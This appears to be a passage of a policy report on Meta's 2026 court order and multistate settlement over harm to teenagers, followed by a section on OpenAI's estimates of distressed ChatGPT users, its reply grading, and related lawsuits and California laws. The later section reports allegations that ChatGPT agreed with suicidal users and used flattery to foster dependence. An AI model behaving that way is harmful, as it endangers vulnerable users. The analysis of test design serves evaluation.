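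There is some evidence that companies have held back on research. Savage says that research on children using virtual-reality headsets was blocked, though Meta disputes this account, and court documents describe other studies that Meta turned down. These events came before the 2026 verdicts, so they are not evidence of the verdicts' effects. Fear of leaks and bad publicity could also explain them. A count of the well-being experiments each company ran before and after March 2026 would be much better evidence, but only the companies could provide it.

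### Why the judge refused to appoint a monitor

New Mexico asked the court to appoint a child safety monitor to supervise Meta. Biedscheid refused, again using the comparison with a factory. He said a factory monitor would usually measure known pollutants and report whether they were within satisfactory levels, but the state's monitor would have had to decide which pollutants to test for and how much of each was acceptable.

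No public body had answered either question for him. The lawyers and their experts chose the measures after the harm had happened and relied on school surveys, medical testimony and whatever the companies had recorded. The trials made much of this evidence public, which years of voluntary reporting had not done. Biedscheid found that Meta's published figures on rule-breaking posts did not adequately inform users of the risks. Lubin, who testified for the state, said these figures measured Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems were.

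The order requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5% over the five years. The limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, though the judge did not explain how he chose it. Meta must report publicly to the court twice a year on its compliance, and the state can ask for penalties if Meta falls short. But the order sets no targets for reducing teenagers' depression or tiredness, so Meta could comply with every term without either improving.

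Meta must also keep its existing research programmes open to outsiders, and university review boards, not Meta, will decide who qualifies. Education Week (2026) notes that the safety measures apply only to children in New Mexico, which limits the good they can do. Teenagers in Arizona and Colorado will keep their night-time notifications, so researchers could compare changes in their sleep with changes in New Mexico, which Britain's nationwide ban will not allow.

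## Meta's 2026 settlement with the states

The judge in New Mexico refused to appoint a monitor for Meta partly because the monitor would have had to decide what to measure. About three weeks later, in a settlement with nearly every other state, Meta accepted an outside auditor who would do much of that job.

The settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, that had begun little more than a week earlier. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were putting their case to a jury first, as a test for the other states. On 26 August 2026, 47 states settled, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The District of Columbia and three territories joined them. Texas made its own agreement with Meta, New Mexico already had its court order, and Florida joined neither agreement.

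The states mainly accused Meta of building features that drive young people to use Instagram and Facebook compulsively, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also accused Meta of deceiving the public about safety, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office had sued it for creating a public nuisance. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

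The settlement is a consent judgment, which means the two sides wrote the terms and a judge then made them a court order. This let the states obtain changes, such as a new autoplay setting, that the New Mexico judge had declined to order.

### What Meta will change and pay

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- *Time.* Teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and can switch off the limit only with a parent's permission.
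- *Night and school.* By default, both services shut teenagers out from midnight to 6am and silence most notifications from 8am to 3pm.
- *Prompts.* A reminder appears after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- *Appearance.* Instagram and Facebook hide like counts from teenagers by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup.
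- *Feed.* Teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's software has not personalised. Parents can require either setting.

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the school-hours rule. This means teenagers can always reach their family, but a stranger who gets past Meta's other restrictions can still message them at night.

The prompts should reach far more teenagers than "Take a Break" did, because nobody has to switch them on. The autoplay setting and the plain feed, like "Take a Break", still depend on someone changing a setting, so most teenagers will probably leave autoplay running unless their parents intervene. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes two critics. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, who runs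 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, thought it relied too heavily on parents to police their children.

Hiding like counts may do little for the average teenager, judging by Instagram's own experiment. The states' evidence helps explain why Meta had not made it the default. According to Platformer, the attorneys general alleged that Meta expected the change to reduce its advertising revenue by 1%, which would have been about $840 million in 2020.

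Meta will pay the 47 states and their partners at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The states can spend the money on after-school programmes and mental health services, among other things. The guaranteed amount is about $1.2 billion a year for ten years, less than 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A participant in a discussion published by Tech Policy Press said the total exceeded some earlier settlements but felt small next to Meta's revenue.

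The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas will receive over $1 billion more. The state's agreement has the same two-hour limit and night block, and also covers like counts, school-hours notifications and the choice of feed. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, called it "a historic settlement" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026). Meta's announcements include Texas in a single deal with 52 attorneys general worth about $18 billion. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) treats the Texas agreement as separate, which explains why published totals differ by about a billion dollars.

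### The auditor's powers

Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor together, and Meta pays the fee. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform picks its own auditor. An auditor that Meta cannot appoint without the states' agreement has less reason to please Meta.

The auditor can interview staff and examine Meta's systems, raw data, internal documents and messages. It can raise concerns directly with the states without Meta's permission. It issues one report a year for five years.

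These powers go well beyond what outsiders had before. However, JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor has access only to "nonprivileged" material, so Meta can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Former staff have said that lawyers blocked some of Meta's research on children, and records of such decisions are the most likely to be privileged.

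The judgment also requires Meta to regularly evaluate how often teenagers come across harmful content and have harmful experiences, such as unwanted contact, and to take steps to reduce both. This gives the auditor more to examine than buttons and settings. Béjar's 2021 survey measured bad experiences, but Meta had no obligation to repeat it or act on the answers.

The auditor sets or approves the metrics, which may prove to be its most important power. Suppose Meta measures bullying as a share of all views, as it has in its public reports, and the figure falls from five in every 10,000 views to four. Meta could announce a 20% improvement. But if bullying posts are scattered at random, a teenager who looks at 1,400 posts a week would still have about a 43% chance of seeing at least one, down from about 50%. If the auditor insisted on counting the teenagers who see bullying instead of the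 views, parents would have a much better idea of what their children see.

The auditor faces the same choice with the new features. It could check whether the 15-minute prompt appears when it should, a test on which Meta would probably score close to 100%, or whether the prompt makes anybody stop.

The Wisconsin Department of Justice expects the auditor and the states to assess the "efficacy" of the features as well as their implementation. To assess efficacy properly, they need a comparison group. Most of Meta's duties begin in late February 2027, so Meta could switch the protections on a month early for a randomly chosen half of its teenage users and survey both halves about their sleep and mood. Nobody would receive a protection later than the judgment requires, so this test would avoid the main objection to TikTok's experiment, which withheld a safeguard the company already had. It would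 miss slow effects, but it could show whether the night block gives teenagers more sleep or just sends them to another app.

### From a finding to a correction

Meta has promised to make it harder for suspicious adults to find teenagers on its services. Suppose its software for spotting these adults works well in English but badly in Spanish. The problem might proceed like this:

1. The auditor compares reports from teenagers with the accounts the software has flagged, using a metric that it set or approved.
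2. It finds that the software misses most of the Spanish-speaking adults whom teenagers have reported, and tells the states' committee.
3. It classifies the problem as a "material gap" in Meta's compliance.
4. Meta has to produce a corrective plan. The judgment sets deadlines of 30 and 90 days for this stage, which even end to end would come to only four months.
5. If Meta does too little, the states can ask the court to enforce the judgment.

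This is much faster than Facebook's repairs to its News Feed ranking or the European Commission's cases on addictive design.

The procedure works best for faults that Meta has no commercial reason to keep, such as a weak Spanish-language filter, which would cost little to improve. Bansal and Hendrix explain that the auditor's recommendations are "non-binding", apart from the duty to correct a material weakness. The auditor might find, for example, that infinite scroll keeps teenagers in the app until the two-hour limit stops them, and recommend a feed with a natural end. Meta could decline and still comply with the judgment, because it never promised to remove infinite scroll.

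### Numbers for age checks and reply times

Two parts of the judgment have numerical targets. Within a year, Meta has to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults accurately enough to meet set thresholds. It also has to send 90% of replies within six hours. No comparable target is known for harm itself, such as a maximum share of teenagers who receive unwanted sexual advances in a week.

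It is easier to set a target for age checks than for unwanted advances, because everybody has a true age. The auditor can run the software on people whose ages it knows and count the mistakes. A target for unwanted advances requires someone to decide how many are too many, and no attorney general would want to announce that it is acceptable for 5% of teenagers to receive them.

The states could have avoided that decision by requiring a percentage reduction, much as New Mexico's judge required a percentage improvement in detecting child abuse images. For example, they could have required Meta to cut the share of under-16s reporting unwanted advances by a fifth, from the 13% in Béjar's survey to 10.4%. Surveys of about 2,400 teenagers before and after would have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, so the auditor could check it cheaply.

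Such a target would have drawbacks. The number might fall because teenagers had moved to Snapchat, or because Meta had made it hard for well-meaning strangers to contact anyone. It could also rise through no fault of Meta's, if a campaign taught teenagers to recognise advances they used to dismiss. These are reasons to let the auditor interpret the result, but they apply to any measure of harm. Without a target, Meta can satisfy its duty to "take steps" even if the steps do not work.

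Béjar, who had testified at the trial the week before, objected to this weakness. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement needs "effectiveness obligations" that produce substantially different results from Meta's past efforts. He also wanted someone independent to measure the harm, saying, "The level of harm … cannot be what Meta says it is." The auditor partly meets this demand because it controls the metrics and can inspect the data, but Meta will still do much of the measuring.

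The age targets reduce children's privacy, because software can learn to recognise children under 13 only from data about them, which privacy law restricts. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* explains that the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for this. The judgment limits how long Meta can delay deleting data, but the states have still accepted that more data will be collected about children in exchange for better protection. EPIC, a privacy organisation, welcomed the settlement but said more would be needed to address the "abusive underlying data practices" that harm users.

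### What the public will see

The states receive the auditor's full reports in confidence, and the public gets a summary. Jeff Allen, chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who have worked on platform safety, thought it important for an independent party to check Meta's claims. But he told Bansal and Hendrix that the public would probably not see the actual data, so parents could not judge for themselves whether Instagram was safe enough. Parents might disagree, for example, about whether a 2% chance each month of a stranger contacting a child is acceptable.

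There are reasons to keep parts of the reports secret. A full description of how Meta spots predators would help them avoid detection, and staff may talk more openly to an auditor who will not publish their words. Neither reason applies to a table of how many teenagers had each kind of bad experience. A summary with that table would answer most of Allen's objection. If the summary only described Meta as substantially compliant, parents would learn no more from it than from the "Medium" ratings in TikTok's risk assessment.

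The judgment also forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The audit does not cover this ban, which is an odd omission because an auditor who has seen the raw data is best placed to notice a misleading claim about it. The attorneys general will have to police Meta's statements themselves, though they can compare its press releases with the confidential report they receive.

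Families have even less power to enforce the terms. JURIST notes that only the participating governments and the courts can do so, because the settlement creates no new right for private parties. The judgment also says it is not intended to set a standard of care elsewhere. This matters in cases like K.G.M.'s, where jurors had to decide what a reasonable platform company would have done, because a plaintiff's lawyer would want to argue that Meta itself now considers two hours a day the reasonable limit.

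The disclaimer may be less useful to Meta than it hoped. A jury will find it harder to believe that a night block is technically impossible once millions of teenagers have one. Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay argued that Meta, by asking a court to approve the changes, had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. That is too strong, since a company can agree to terms it thinks a court could not impose. The thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicted that Meta would fail to stop its losses from them.

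### A research foundation

The auditor examines whether Meta keeps its promises. A second body, which Meta (2026) calls an "independent social media research foundation", will study how social media affects teenagers. Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent.

Such a foundation could supply evidence about teenagers that the earlier experiments and surveys did not. If researchers could link a teenager's Instagram use to months of answers about sleep and mood, they would at least know which came first.

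Asking for consent is right, but many teenagers would also need a parent's permission. A 14-year-old who hides an eating disorder from her parents is unlikely to ask them to sign a form about it, so the foundation may learn little about some of the teenagers it most needs to understand.

In its announcement, Meta gave no budget for the foundation and did not say who would run it. Those details will determine how independent the foundation is. If Meta could appoint the foundation's directors, decide each year whether to renew its funding, or refuse particular requests for data, the foundation would resemble Project Mercury rather than the 2020 election study, whose findings Meta could not block.

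The data may not show which version of the product each volunteer had in Meta's A/B tests, and the foundation would need to know this to separate a feature's effects from other causes.

### Terms that depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app simply move to another. There is an obvious commercial motive for this argument, but it is also plausible, and the New Mexico judge took the same risk seriously. The judgment responds with a set of terms that come into force only if Meta's competitors accept equivalent duties:

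| | Meta alone | If its rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both services | One hour on each service |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Minimum duration of both | Five years | Ten years |
| Payments under the multistate judgment | $12.2 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

The tighter daily limit is less strict than it looks. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but one who splits their time evenly between Instagram and Facebook could still use them for two hours a day. The longer night block would probably do more good, since a 13-year-old who gets up at seven for school should be asleep well before midnight.

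According to Bansal and Hendrix, competitors can join by settling with the states, by becoming subject to laws that impose equivalent duties, or by complying voluntarily and letting someone verify it. Bansal and Hendrix name TikTok, YouTube and Snap as the firms that must be bound. Meta named only YouTube and TikTok in its announcement, and added that each must pay an amount equal to Meta's contingent payment, about $5.3 billion with Texas included. A new law would therefore probably not release the extra money unless the rivals paid too.

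If TikTok and YouTube both paid in full, the states would collect $10.6 billion from them and a further $5.3 billion from Meta. This gives the attorneys general a strong reason to pursue both companies. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for child safety, thought Meta could use the terms as leverage against its competitors, but also that the terms might create something close to a national standard. Both are possible. Meta would pay more, but its rivals would also have to pay and would face the same restrictions.

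Meta does not seem to have expected its rivals to join soon. It told investors to expect a legal expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly what its guaranteed $12.7 billion (including Texas) is worth today if it pays in ten equal instalments and the interest rate is 5%. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it considers the loss probable and can estimate it, so Meta seems to have left out the contingent $5.3 billion because it did not think its rivals were likely to join.

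Other clauses link the settlement to later deals. If a state settles comparable claims with a competitor on terms more favourable to that company, it must offer Meta the same terms. A state that gave Snap a more lenient settlement would weaken its own protections on Instagram. If Meta agrees to stricter terms with one state, all of them get those terms within 30 days. This gives Meta a reason to refuse any such request, because a concession to Vermont would also apply in California.

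The judgment also provides for future competitors. If at least five million teenagers use a similar service for at least 30 minutes a day, four months in a row, the condition that the industry has adopted the terms could lapse. Otherwise, Meta might have to keep the tighter limits while its teenage users left for a new service that had none.

Clay Calvert, who studies technology policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the terms a "clear off-ramp" for Google and TikTok from future state lawsuits, but said the two companies might reject the design changes or the price. Within hours of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging both companies to adopt the same measures. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, said the framework would work "only" if all of Meta's peers joined. That is an overstatement, because some teenagers who lose access to Instagram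 at midnight will go to sleep rather than switch to another app.

### Did the states get enough?

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the settlement delivered "real change, real transparency". Others who signed it were more cautious. Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts called it "only the first step", and Wisconsin's Department of Justice described it as a "down payment" on a safer industry.

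Raúl Torrez, who had taken Meta to trial in New Mexico, was the most critical of the attorneys general. He argued that the settlement left out protections his state had already won (Fortune, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026). New Mexico's terms are not always stronger, however. Its time limit averages three hours a day, compared with two in the settlement, although a parent can remove the settlement's limit. Swift (2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor key to the settlement and an example of the "compliance teeth" that New Mexico lacks, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect.

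Béjar warned parents and officials not to treat the settlement as an "all clear". Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, was more forgiving, noting that both sides compromise in any voluntary settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. He is right that critics should compare the deal with what the states could otherwise have obtained. A verdict might have brought more money, but only after appeals, and a judge worried about free speech might have ordered fewer changes to the feed. But the terms critics most wanted, such as a target for reducing harm and a public table of results, would have done little to limit Meta's free-speech rights or revenue if its protections work, so the states could reasonably have pressed harder for them.

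As written, the settlement takes several decisions away from Meta. The auditor sets or approves the measures, so Meta can no longer choose them alone. Meta still collects most of the data, but the auditor can check its figures against the raw records. The states see the full results, and the public sees a summary. A material gap leads to a corrective plan and possibly to court, so employees no longer have to persuade their superiors that a problem deserves attention. But no public body has decided how much harm is unacceptable, so the auditor will have to judge a rate of unwanted advances without a limit to compare it with.

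The judgment has been in force since 26 August. The parties had until about 26 October to agree on an auditor, unless they extended the deadline. The age checks must meet their thresholds by late August 2027. The annual audits last five years, but most of Meta's duties last ten, so after the final audit report the states will have to find their own evidence of whether Meta is still complying.

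## ChatGPT and users in mental distress

A chatbot's replies come from the software of the company that runs it, whereas Instagram mostly shows people what others have posted. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, therefore has to decide what counts as a good answer to a suicidal user, and it can change that answer for everyone at once by retraining its model.

OpenAI has been more open about distressed users than Meta was about unhappy teenagers. In October 2025 it published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. No law required this, and nobody had leaked the figures. But two months earlier, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued the company over his suicide.

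### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's staff wrote guides that describe each kind of conversation and the replies they did and did not want. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the resulting estimates. The table adds the number of people each estimate would represent if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, roughly the total that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month.

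| What the conversations suggested | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI worries about attachment when it seems to come at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations.

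Such rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users discuss suicidal plans and the software finds nine of them. If it also wrongly flags six of the other 9,990, it will report 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%, when the true rate is 0.10%. If it wrongly flags 12, it will report 0.21%. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method could change its figures considerably, but it did not publish its error rates.

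A weekly share also leaves the yearly number of people very uncertain. It could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed these signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

### Did ChatGPT make them better or worse?

OpenAI's figures measure how many users show signs of distress, not how ChatGPT affects them. As the company pointed out, emotional distress exists in every society, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are distressed. Some of the 1.2 million people may be alive because ChatGPT persuaded them to call someone. Others may have got worse because it agreed with them, and for many it may have made no difference.

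Emotional attachment is a partial exception, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But someone who relies on it might otherwise have relied on another chatbot, or had nobody to talk to.

An experiment could show which replies help. Suppose clinicians disagree about whether a reply to a user who mentions suicide should give a hotline number immediately or first ask what has happened. Such disagreements must be common, because OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI could choose one of the two replies at random when its software first flagged a user, then compare the two groups of users over the next three months.

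OpenAI would need about 73,000 people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between suicide attempt rates of 2% and 1.8%. It probably flags far more people than that in a week. Finding out what happened to them would be harder. The people who fared worst would be the least likely to answer a survey, so researchers would need permission to check hospital and death records. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial.

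This experiment would compare two replies. To learn whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, researchers need a group of people who do not use it.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 people, but it had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

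*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) concludes that the kind of interaction influenced users' psychosocial outcomes. It also reports that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less. The second finding attracted more attention, but it is weaker evidence that chatbot use had an effect, because participants chose how long to chat and lonely people may have had more reason to chat for longer.

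The trial was also too small to detect modest effects. About 327 people used each kind of interface, so a comparison between two kinds could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. That threshold is more than twice the improvement from giving up Facebook in the 2018 experiment.

A newer trial did include a group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companionship app, or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships, although people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their relationships more.

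With about 90 people in each group, this trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so it cannot rule out a smaller benefit or harm. Ten minutes a day is also very different from confiding in a chatbot for hours at night.

Neither trial provides much evidence about people in crisis. Among 981 typical ChatGPT users, only one or two would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Trials of general users can therefore miss serious harm to the people OpenAI counted.

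### How OpenAI graded its replies

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 and measured the improvement in three ways. It estimated how much less often replies in real conversations fell short of its guides. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies from the updated model and the older GPT-4o. It also ran automated tests on difficult conversations.

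| Subject | Fewer poor replies in real use | Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Pass rate on automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians also found an improvement, but it was smaller than in the automated tests. On emotional reliance, the automated test's failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction, while the clinicians found only 42% fewer poor replies. The comparisons used different conversations and different older models, so the figures need not match, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on the automated scores alone.

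Language models did the automated grading, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to judge its replies, so a high score shows that the training worked, whether or not the guides describe what helps a suicidal person.

OpenAI also built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes a new model look better by comparison. If the October model had become worse at conversations that the August model handled well, tests built from the August model's failures would include few of them.

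The reductions in real use are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the rates they were calculated from. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies went from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) also reports an improvement without giving a baseline. It says that safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations, which could mean from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The update it describes lets ChatGPT use short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. This addresses a real weakness, since a request that seems harmless on its own may look different given what the user wrote the day before. The publication gives no new estimate of how many users are in distress.

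Outsiders could repeat part of this work by writing difficult conversations, trying them on ChatGPT and asking clinicians to grade the replies. But they cannot reproduce OpenAI's scores without its test conversations and the old versions of its models, and they cannot check its estimates for real use without access to private chats.

### The families' lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn’t make a hard moment worse".

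OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both points matter, but neither settles the case, because an earlier illness can make a user more vulnerable to a bad reply, and directing him to help many times does not undo the harm from such a reply.

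Part of Adam Raine's case is easier to judge than K.G.M.'s because jurors can read what ChatGPT wrote in the chat log, while nobody can reconstruct exactly how infinite scroll affected a child. Jurors will still have to decide what Raine would have done without those replies.

Strict product liability does not require proof that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains the Raines' argument that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI's own figures could help them, because California lets plaintiffs in strict product liability cases cite a later improvement as evidence, though not to prove negligence. The clinicians compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* identifies as the model in the coordinated California cases.

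The Raines' case is now part of a much larger group of lawsuits. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that a judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 suits in San Francisco, and that there were 33 by 1 December. Judge Ethan Schulman has approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, but the cases are still at an early stage. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the litigation could last for years.

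Many of the plaintiffs' cases concern adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose deaths feature in the first suits. Three of them were adults, so laws that protect only children would not have covered them.

In a separate federal suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. A judge refused in April 2026 to halt the case while related state proceedings continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

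The first major case of this kind was against another firm, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that this classification brings in a well-developed body of liability law. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her case is unlikely to produce a verdict.

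### State and federal officials

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The states also say that OpenAI released models without enough testing and used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. The cases are pending in nine state courts, which could reach different conclusions about the same product.

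In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, ordered seven firms, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing a firm of breaking the law. The answers can provide evidence for a public report or a later case, but the orders don't require firms to limit harm. The commission's similar study of social media and video firms took nearly four years.

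### California's two chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires firms that offer a companion chatbot to have a procedure for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts, the firm must refer them to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

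The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies, since *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a system can be covered without being designed for companionship. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some of their key products.

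From July 2027, firms must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their procedures and on how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office will publish data from these reports. The number of referrals will be very hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if the software got better at noticing them, or if the chatbot became more popular. It also includes repeat referrals of the same user, so by OpenAI's account, Adam Raine alone would have added more than 100.

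According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the law required firms to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It also required regular outside audits. The final law still requires firms to measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", but they do not have to report the results.

A second law, named after Adam Raine, restores the audits for chatbots that children may use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Firms must determine users' ages or apply many of the child protections to everyone. They must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, children can use a chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change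 those limits. The chatbot must not encourage children to rely on it for emotional support.

The change between the two laws seems to leave a gap in the duties towards known minors. From 1 January 2027 the new law removes the old duties, such as reminding minors every three hours to take a break, but the replacement duties begin six months later.

The first audits are due by January 2029. Auditors must describe any tests of whether the safeguards work, which is more than the EU requires. However, the law does not make firms run an experiment. The public will get a high-level summary, while the state's attorney general can demand the full report for cause. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

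Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the bill too prescriptive and burdensome, and another group said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to a later California Assembly analysis. The final law partly addresses the concern about startups by exempting firms with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032.

### Who decides what counts as a good reply?

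OpenAI chose what to count, defined a good reply and did the measuring, with advice from clinicians it recruited. It publishes percentages but not its test conversations or error rates. California will add a public count of referrals in 2027, and more may come out in court.

No public body has said what rate of bad replies is acceptable. The 91% pass rate on OpenAI's suicide test could be excellent if clinicians would do no better on the same conversations, or alarming if the 9% of failures included replies that encouraged users to die. A firm can face damages or penalties under California's laws, but these aren't tied to a particular failure rate.

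A health agency could set such a rate more easily for chatbots than for social media feeds. It could pay independent clinicians to write several thousand conversations, decide which failures are serious, and run the same test on every large chatbot. If the agency kept the conversations secret and replaced them regularly, firms could not train their models to pass the test. The test would not require private chats or experiments on people in distress, although the agency would still need evidence from real users about which replies help. Without such a standard, a jury in the Raines' case would have to decide what an ordinary customer expects a chatbot to write to a suicidal 16-year-old.
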